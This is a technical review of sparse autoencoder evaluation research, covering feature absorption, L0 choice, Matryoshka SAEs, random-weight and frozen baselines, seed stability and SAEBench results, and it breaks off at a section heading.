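Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied from token to token, its latent still fired on shared tokens, but weakly. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22, a total of 1.49 instead of 2. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent stopped firing. The general latent also fired weakly on shared tokens, at 0.67 instead of 1, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. L0 counts a weak latent as active,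 so it does not reveal partial absorption.

A sparsity penalty can also damage a hierarchy from the other side, by removing the specific latents and keeping only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for this and derive when it pays. Suppose $k$ specific features are present at once, and each contributes the shared general direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly and cost $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active latent. The general latent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. It is the cheaper option when

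$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and three specific features present, that is 0.75. With only one present, the general latent is never the better option, because both options use one latent and only the general one leaves an error. On synthetic data, TopK SAEs matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from real SAEs is more indirect. It comes from one small model, Pythia-160m, and relies on a statistic that Zhang and colleagues developed after finding that family size dominated their preregistered measure. They then confirmed the new statistic on unseen groups of words.

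### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by studying first-letter spelling, where correct behaviour is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and recorded the residual stream at that word. They then trained linear probes on these activations. Linear probes are classifiers, and these learned one direction per letter from labelled examples. For each letter, they took the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and tested it as a classifier. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

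No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) with recall (what share of the right words it fires on). Low-L0 SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while high-L0 SAEs tended to have the reverse.

In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

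Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing what remained had no significant effect, which is good evidence that the language model was using the absorbed part. A researcher who looked just at examples on which latent 6510 fires would see only words that start with S and would probably conclude that it tracks the letter.

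Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one concept among several latents. In a layer 0 SAE, for example, "starts with L" has one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase. Split latents are easy to find and their meaning is clear. With absorption, a latent appears to track a concept but fails to activate on some seemingly arbitrary examples of it.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

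1. For each letter, they find the latent, or the set of split latents, that best classifies it.
2. They collect the words that the probe gets right but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. They estimate how much every other active latent contributes to the model's spelling of each such word.
4. They count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 in its effect on the model's output scores.
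5. They divide the number of absorptions by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

The absorption rate rose with dictionary width and fell with L0. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are probably too low, since the rule misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later position in the text. The rate doesn't estimate the share of all latents that fail to fire where they should, because the thresholds were chosen by inspecting the data and first letters are only one kind of feature.

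### Setting L0 too low or too high

A wrong L0 can corrupt latents even when no feature implies another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from known features, so they knew the average number of features present per token, which they call the true L0.

Their smallest model has five features, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. One of them, $f_0$, is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of $f_0$. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of $f_0$. With no correlation, there was no mixing. The mixing got worse as L0 fell further below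 2, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

Negative correlations are more worrying than positive ones because they are common in language. Harry Potter rarely comes up in French poetry, so if an SAE's L0 is too low, its latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature, along with components of many other unrelated features.

A larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 shows both kinds of error. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and the latents for common features were worst. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. The paper calls the results at high L0 degenerate solutions. They probably arise because an SAE that can activate more latents than it needs can reconstruct the same activation from many different combinations, and the loss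 does not favor the correct one.

The right L0 also depends on the width of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of features that the dictionary was too small to include.

### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

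For the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one whose latents they had set to the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. When 11 features are present and only five latents may fire, the correct SAE has to leave out about six features. A latent that mixes in a little of the features that usually occur with its own can recover part of what is missing.

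Suppose two features have length one, with $f_1$ present alone on 40% of tokens, both present on another 40%, and neither on the rest. The SAE has two latents of length one and no offsets, and only one latent may fire per token. The first two dictionaries below come from the paper's example, and the third is the absorbing dictionary from the derivation above.

| Latents | Squared error, $f_1$ alone | Squared error, both present | MSE | Explained variance |
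|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0% |
| $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, rescaled, and $f_2$ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 62% |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All three have an L0 of 0.8. The correct dictionary scores no better than the mean activation on the logged metrics, and the one with complete absorption scores perfectly.

The paper also proves that, for any number of features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when too few latents may fire. The proof is for SAEs without offsets, and it implies that such an SAE should mix in any feature it sometimes has to leave out, correlated or not. The trained SAEs didn't do this with independent features, probably because they have an offset $b_{dec}$. The offset can supply the average amount of whatever the SAE leaves out, so mixing another feature into a latent reduces the error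 only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. This would also explain the negative mixing, which doesn't follow from the proof as written.

### A detector based on decoder projections

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If a latent's decoder direction contains a single feature, its projection on most activations should be close to zero, because that feature is usually absent. If the direction contains bits of many features, nearly any activation will have something in common with it. Their statistic, the $n$th decoder projection score, turns this into a number:

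1. Subtract $b_{dec}$ from each of the $b$ activations in a batch, and take the dot product of the result with each of the $m$ decoder directions.
2. Put all $b \times m$ values in one list, sorted from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position $n \times b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0.

A lower value suggests less mixing. In the 50-feature model, the statistic was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ tested, and it was nearly flat just above that. The same held for JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed L0 but whose L0 stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

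Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. They compared the statistic with results from sparse probing, which trains a classifier for a known concept on only a few latents and scores its accuracy, on more than 100 tasks. On Llama, the statistic had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was very high at low L0, dropped to an elbow at an L0 of about 200, and then changed little over a long range that included its actual minimum. In both models, sparse probing accuracy was highest at the elbow, near 200. On layer 12 of Gemma, the statistic was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250.

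The match with sparse probing is encouraging, but it is a weaker test of the detector than it first appears, because taking the minimum, the rule that worked on the toy models, would have given a higher L0 than the elbow on layer 5 of Gemma. The result also depends on $n$. At layer 12, the JumpReLU SAEs had a clear minimum at an L0 of 200 to 250 only with $n = 16{,}000$, about half the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the statistic is not a perfect guide and is most useful for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

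A single best L0 may not exist. At layer 12, most projections were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of very large projections appeared at 750. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. This could be why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0.

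The revised version of the paper relies on a simpler statistic, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If two latents contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra feature, their similarity rises by about $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. This increase can be smaller than the average absolute similarity between random directions, which is about 0.03 in 768 dimensions. It is 0.04 when each latent contains 0.2 of the shared feature, but only 0.01 when each contains 0.1.

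Either statistic requires training several SAEs at different values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run. This worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones, partly because an SAE whose L0 drops too low, even briefly, may never recover.

### Whether most SAEs are too sparse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Among the SAEs that appear in both SAELens and Neuronpedia with a recorded L0, they found that most were below 100. Based on their own analysis, they favour an L0 of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

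The toy results are strong evidence that too low an L0 does harm. The claim about most SAEs is less well supported because it applies a figure from a few layers of two small models to SAEs of many widths, layers and models. The paper's own result for narrow SAEs implies that the right L0 changes with width. Its authors also acknowledge that they tested few layers because each sweep takes a lot of compute, assumed that features are directions, and did not test plain TopK SAEs.

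In the earlier first-letter experiments, the best single latents for each letter came from SAEs with lower L0s, 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from this, because the results varied from letter to letter. The two measures also differ, since a sparse probe can combine several latents and the first-letter test used only one. But absorption is lower at higher L0, which supports the later paper's higher values. An L0 of 30 at the middle layer of a model like Gemma 2 2B is probably too low, but the evidence for exactly 200 is weak.

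### What a better curve can mean

These results weaken the case for comparing SAEs by their sparsity-fidelity curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted this curve for SAEs trained on the 50-feature model and for an SAE with the true features. The trained SAEs scored higher at every L0 below the true L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, they explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, even though their latents had little to do with any feature. Researchers relying on this comparison would discard a training method that always found the correct dictionary.

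Absorption similarly moves an SAE to the left on the plot, because the SAE reaches the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. Absorption can happen even when L0 isn't too low. In the two-feature derivation, the sparsity penalty favours it whenever the specific feature occurs at all.

The curve is still useful for spotting an SAE that has trained badly, because a score far below that of other SAEs with the same L0 and width needs some explanation. A gap of a few points between two well-trained SAEs doesn't show which is better at finding features, because the higher score may come from mixing them.

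### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs make this trade deliberately. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that the first part of the dictionary has to work without the rest. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the whole dictionary, and add up the reconstruction errors:

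$$L(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert x - \left(b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} z_i w_i\right)\right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

The encoder computes the latent strengths once. Here $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $L_{aux}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five errors, so they reduce the loss most by learning general features, while the last 34,816 contribute to only one and can specialise.

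The two-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent, and the features have the same frequencies as before, 25% and 5%. If the general latent fires on shared tokens as it should, the small dictionary misses only $f_2$ there, which adds $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ to the loss. If the specific latent has absorbed the general feature, the small dictionary outputs nothing on shared tokens and misses both features, which adds $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$. The full dictionary reconstructs everything in both cases. Absorption still lowers L0 by 0.05, but it now raises the error by 0.05, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent is above 1. In an ordinary SAE, any positive penalty is enough.

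On synthetic data with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE's general latents did not fire when a more specific latent was active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered features close to the true ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on Lily and Sue, because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same sparsity kept both the general latent and latents for the individual names.

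The results below are from the comparison with a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40 and 65,536 latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

A sparsity-fidelity curve shows only the first row, where the Matryoshka SAE does worse. The language model's loss with SAE reconstructions spliced in was about the same for both SAEs at larger values of L0. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionary sizes took about 50% longer.

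The smallest of the nested dictionaries is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix correlated features. In the two-feature example, a single latent reconstructs the activations best if its direction leans about 13 degrees from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, which cuts the small dictionary's error from 0.05 to about 0.04. Minimising the full dictionary's error pulls the latent back towards $f_1$, so the final lean should be smaller. Bussmann and colleagues did see small traces of other features in the latents of their synthetic experiment. Zhang and colleagues also predict that Matryoshka SAEs lose specific features at a lower sparsity penalty than ordinary SAEs do. If the general latent is fixed in place, a specific latent stops reducing the total loss at $\lambda = \alpha^2$, whereas an ordinary SAE with three specific features present would keep them up to $1.5\alpha^2$. They present this as a hypothesis,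 though it held in their synthetic tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes that Matryoshka training does not fully resolve the failures of SAEs, and proposes a further training method to reduce redundancy among the latents.

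## What random and untrained baselines score

If wrong latents can reconstruct activations well, an SAE's score means little without a baseline from an SAE that had no chance of learning the right ones. Researchers have measured such baselines by freezing part of the SAE at random values and by training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. They have also trained the same SAE from different seeds (random starting weights) to see whether the runs find the same latents.

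### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted versions of each SAE next to an ordinary one, with the same data order and hyperparameters:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, while the encoder trains as usual.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move a little. If a training step takes a direction below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, the program moves it back to that limit.
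- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder directions random, so chance largely decides which contexts activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still train.

Most of the SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. In sparse probing, the classifier uses one latent per concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the evaluator copies latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to change one fact about Paris, such as its country, and leave others, such as its language, unchanged. The score averages success at both.

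| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88, while guessing scores 0.5. These figures come from one run and 200 latents per SAE. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

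Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures come from two different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The other 19 comparisons aren't evidence of equality, since three seeds are too few to reveal a small difference in a noisy score. Chanin reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that several standard SAE tests give noticeably different results when rerun on the same SAE with a new seed.

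### How random directions explain variance

The Frozen Decoder's score depends on how its decoder directions are drawn. It was 0.570 when Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, and 0.430 when they drew them uniformly.

Rough geometry gives almost the same number for data with no structure at all. In 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosine between an activation and a random direction averages $1/2304$. But the encoder can choose the 160 best-aligned directions out of 73,728, and for those the average is about ten times larger. Their sum is

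$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{160} \cos^2\theta_i \approx 160 \times \frac{10}{2304} \approx 0.70$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the activation and direction $i$. The best reconstruction from these directions explains about $s/(1+s) \approx 41\%$ of the variance. The denominator is there because the chosen directions all lean towards the activation and so partly repeat one another. The match with 0.430 must be partly luck, since real activations are not a round cloud. Still, a wide dictionary with a generous L0 earns a good part of its explained variance before it learns any feature.

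A fairer way to report the trained SAE's 0.852 is by how much of the baseline's error it removes:

$$\frac{0.852 - 0.570}{1 - 0.570} \approx 66\%$$

Against the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the figure is 31%.

### How much the frozen parts restrict

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the encoder without restriction, so a latent can learn to fire on the right tokens even if its decoder direction is wrong. The Frozen Encoder, the only baseline that restricts firing, did worst on probing. The decoder baselines' good scores therefore mostly show that these two tests don't measure decoder directions.

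The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, if feature directions are random. So no latent can match a feature exactly. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value $r$ and still move a long way towards a feature $f$ at right angles to it:

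$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

Tighter limits weaken this objection somewhat. With a limit of 0.95, the component along $f$ can be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691 at this limit, but the probing score (0.637) and editing score (0.681) were not far below their values at the looser limit. The editing score may have dropped little because the evaluator trains a mask that selects which latents to swap, and many poorly aligned latents can make the edit together.

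Editing scores should also be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing, which should be about 0.5 because it leaves every other fact intact. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every baseline scored at least 0.49, so this tie means little. On Llama 3 8B, a failed baseline with zero explained variance and chance-level probing still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only the layer 12 scores are far enough above 0.5 for a useful comparison.

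If a trained SAE scores no better than a baseline with one component frozen, the score can't be evidence that training got that component right. This doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

They observed a JumpReLU run in which explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, against a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. An explained variance curve that flattens early is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has settled.

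### Explained variance against known features

On synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues could count the features each SAE found. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the right width and L0. A feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| Architecture | Explained variance, unequal frequencies | Features found, unequal frequencies | Features found, equal frequencies |
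|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 0.71 | 43% | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% | almost none |

In the unequal setting, feature frequencies ranged from about one token in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by recovering only those. The SAEs found almost only the most common features.

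The setting is harder than a real language model in one respect, because 20 overlapping features in 100 dimensions interfere with each other a lot. If each encoder direction equaled a true feature and the threshold let through half of the features that are present, it would let through about 10 correct features and 40 absent ones. With 160 of 73,728 features present in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives 80 correct and about 5 absent. Real SAEs may therefore recover more than 7–9% of features. The comparison between architectures still holds, since one SAE recovered 43% of the features and others recovered under 10% at the same explained variance.

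The researchers also ran the four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, explained variance was 0.90 for TopK, 0.84 for JumpReLU, 0.80 for BatchTopK and 0.77 for Matryoshka. The average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31, respectively. They present this as confirming their result, and the absolute values do confirm it, because BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.80 even though its latents matched the true features very poorly. But both measures put the architectures in the same order, so explained variance ranked these SAEs correctly.

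### SAEs on language models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. In some copies, they replaced the weight matrices with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices. Other copies used the published Pythia weights from before training began. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different input vector each time.

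| Metric | Trained against randomised models | Noise control |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Similar | Often far lower |
| Automated interpretability | Similar in larger models, lower for random weights in the smallest | Near chance |
| Loss recovered | No meaningful comparison | |
| Token entropy | Lower for random weights, and rises with depth only in trained models | High at every layer |

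Loss recovered is uninformative for a random model, because the model predicts text very badly with or without a spliced-in reconstruction. The score divides by the gap between the model's intact and ablated losses, and that gap has no useful meaning.

Token entropy measures how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$, then

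$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v) \ln p_i(v)$$

A latent that fires only on the word "papers" has an entropy of zero. On random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, because the noise control also had it. Only the trained models had many latents that fired on varied tokens and still matched their descriptions.

A simple argument explains why SAEs work at all on random weights. If an input is already a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

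$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths $z$ and different directions. Text has sparse structure before a model processes it, because each position holds one word out of tens of thousands. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that a random network with ReLU neurons can make its inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of SAEs argued that random models produce single-token latents, which are the easiest kind for a language model to describe, and that the scoring was at fault. One participant cited a latent he had found that tracks position in the text, a kind he did not expect on random weights. Participants also noted that Anthropic had run the same control in 2023 on a one-layer model. Its researchers found many single-token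 latents but could make little sense of the others.

The reply is right about the cause, and the entropy results support it. But the average interpretability score is still unreliable as evidence of learned computation, because single-token latents raise it for trained models too. The control shows that the statistics of text can produce good explained variance and a good interpretability score without any learned computation. An SAE that finds single-token latents in a random transformer may still be describing that transformer correctly, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge.

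### Runs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They compared two SAEs by pairing each latent in one with a unique partner in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

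SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 30% of their latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents) and 42% on Pythia-160M (32,768 latents). Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and higher $k$, and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, but on average they were less interpretable than the shared ones.

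Paulo and Belrose don't list explained variance for each seed, but Korznikov and colleagues do for SAEs of similar width. The explained variance of their trained SAEs varied by 0.001 or less across three seeds, so the runs would look the same on a dashboard.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities on the same SAEs, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. One ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B had a loss recovered of 99.3% with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs, loss recovered was also close to the reference, but only 2% of latents met the 0.7 criterion at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, runs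 with different seeds would probably have agreed even less.

Low overlap between runs doesn't mean that about 70% of the latents in the Llama SAE are wrong. Two perfect SAEs with 131,072 latents each could learn different subsets of a language model's features. If the model had a million features, random subsets of that size would share only 13%. Two of Paulo and Belrose's results count against this explanation. The share of latents unique to one run seemed to level off as they added seeds, and wider dictionaries overlapped less, whereas larger subsets of a fixed pool should overlap more. But wider SAEs may overlap less because they need more training to converge.

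SAEs trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong, because absorption and the mixing of correlated features lower the training loss in every run. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. TopK usually has the better sparsity-fidelity curve, so a researcher choosing by that curve would usually pick the less reproducible method.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. The average was about 75%, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable latents barely changed explained variance or the language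 model's loss, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to offset their lower activity.

This explains how logged scores can agree while dictionaries differ, since the scores come mostly from latents that the runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents aren't noise, because their directions span a similar subspace in every run, though each SAE divides it up differently. A classifier trained to pick out unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This is reassuring if the goal is to learn what a network represents in general. It helps less if the goal is to label one latent and treat it as a unit of the model, because another seed would have produced a different unit. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the model's features.

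Making SAE latents more stable across training runs may not reduce reconstruction quality much. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often, and then trained these SAEs briefly. Their explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE.

### Controls that a training run could log

The additional metric that needs the least compute and memory is the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its starting value. It requires one stored copy of the initial decoder, about 680 megabytes for 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, and one dot product per latent at each evaluation. If explained variance has levelled off while most similarities are still falling, the dictionary is still changing.

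Training a second seed takes less compute than a second complete run, because the language model needs to produce the activations for both SAEs only once. Finding each latent's nearest neighbour in the other SAE by decoder similarity then takes about $10^{13}$ multiplications for the dictionary above, or seconds on a large GPU. Both seed studies found that nearest neighbours give almost the same shared fraction as one-to-one pairing. A Frozen Decoder SAE can train on the same activations too, and its explained variance is a baseline for the main curve that accounts for width and L0. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours on one GPU when run separately, so a research group might train the baselines once per layer and sparsity level and reuse them.

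Computing token entropy requires knowing which token each activation came from. Storing one integer beside each vector in the buffer preserves this through shuffling, and tracking a fixed sample of a few hundred latents keeps the table of counts small. The randomised language model is the control that takes the most compute, because its activations are different and it needs its own forward passes as well as its own SAE. It makes more sense as a one-off test of a new metric than as a curve on every dashboard.

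## How well the logged metrics predict tests of interpretability

SAEs that score well on explained variance and loss recovered might have better latents most of the time, though neither metric guarantees good latents. Researchers check this by scoring many SAEs on both the logged metrics and tests that examine the latents more directly. The comparison is only as reliable as those tests, and SAEs with frozen random parts have scored close to fully trained ones on several of them.

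### The tests

*SAEBench* combines eight measurements. They include loss recovered, the absorption rate and a test of whether a researcher can use latents to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The other five are the usual stand-ins for interpretability:

- Automated interpretability tests a latent's description on 14 new passages. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71% on a latent that fires on none of them.
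- Sparse probing uses between one and five latents per concept. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.
- RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Its "cause" score measures whether the intended fact changes, its "isolation" score whether other facts stay the same, and its "disentangle" score is the average of the two.
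- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that learned to recognise professions from data in which every doctor is male. The evaluator sets to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how far the classifier's accuracy recovers.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions, removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one of them, and subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.

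The SCR score is the share of the accuracy gap that closes:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on balanced data, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, the unbiased one is 90% accurate, and removing ten latents raises the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5.

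### What SAEBench found

The SAEBench team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order for all of them. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

A researcher who chose an architecture by its sparsity-fidelity curve would have rejected the one that did best on most of the tests. At an L0 below 100, the architectures had a clear ranking by loss recovered on Gemma, with BatchTopK best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (which uses a modified sparsity penalty) and plain ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss discourages absorption, were fifth of seven, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 they had the best scores on five of the eight measurements: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They beat the other architectures by 30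 to 40% on absorption and SCR.

In other comparisons too, SAEs that recovered less of the loss sometimes did better on tests of interpretability. P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the loss. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, yet the widest ones, at an L0 above 200, were the best at sparse probing with one latent.

Widening the dictionary improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every architecture. For most of them it also worsened absorption and lowered the SCR score, and only Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided these effects. The SCR score still fell when SAEBench varied the number of latents removed, which suggests that the decline doesn't occur only because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

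*SAEBench* concludes that a good sparsity-fidelity curve is necessary but not sufficient. The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M it did not appear in SCR at all. The team suspects that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The best L0 also depended on the test. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, while automated interpretability often did better at low values. The team recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise.

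### How much the tests vary from run to run

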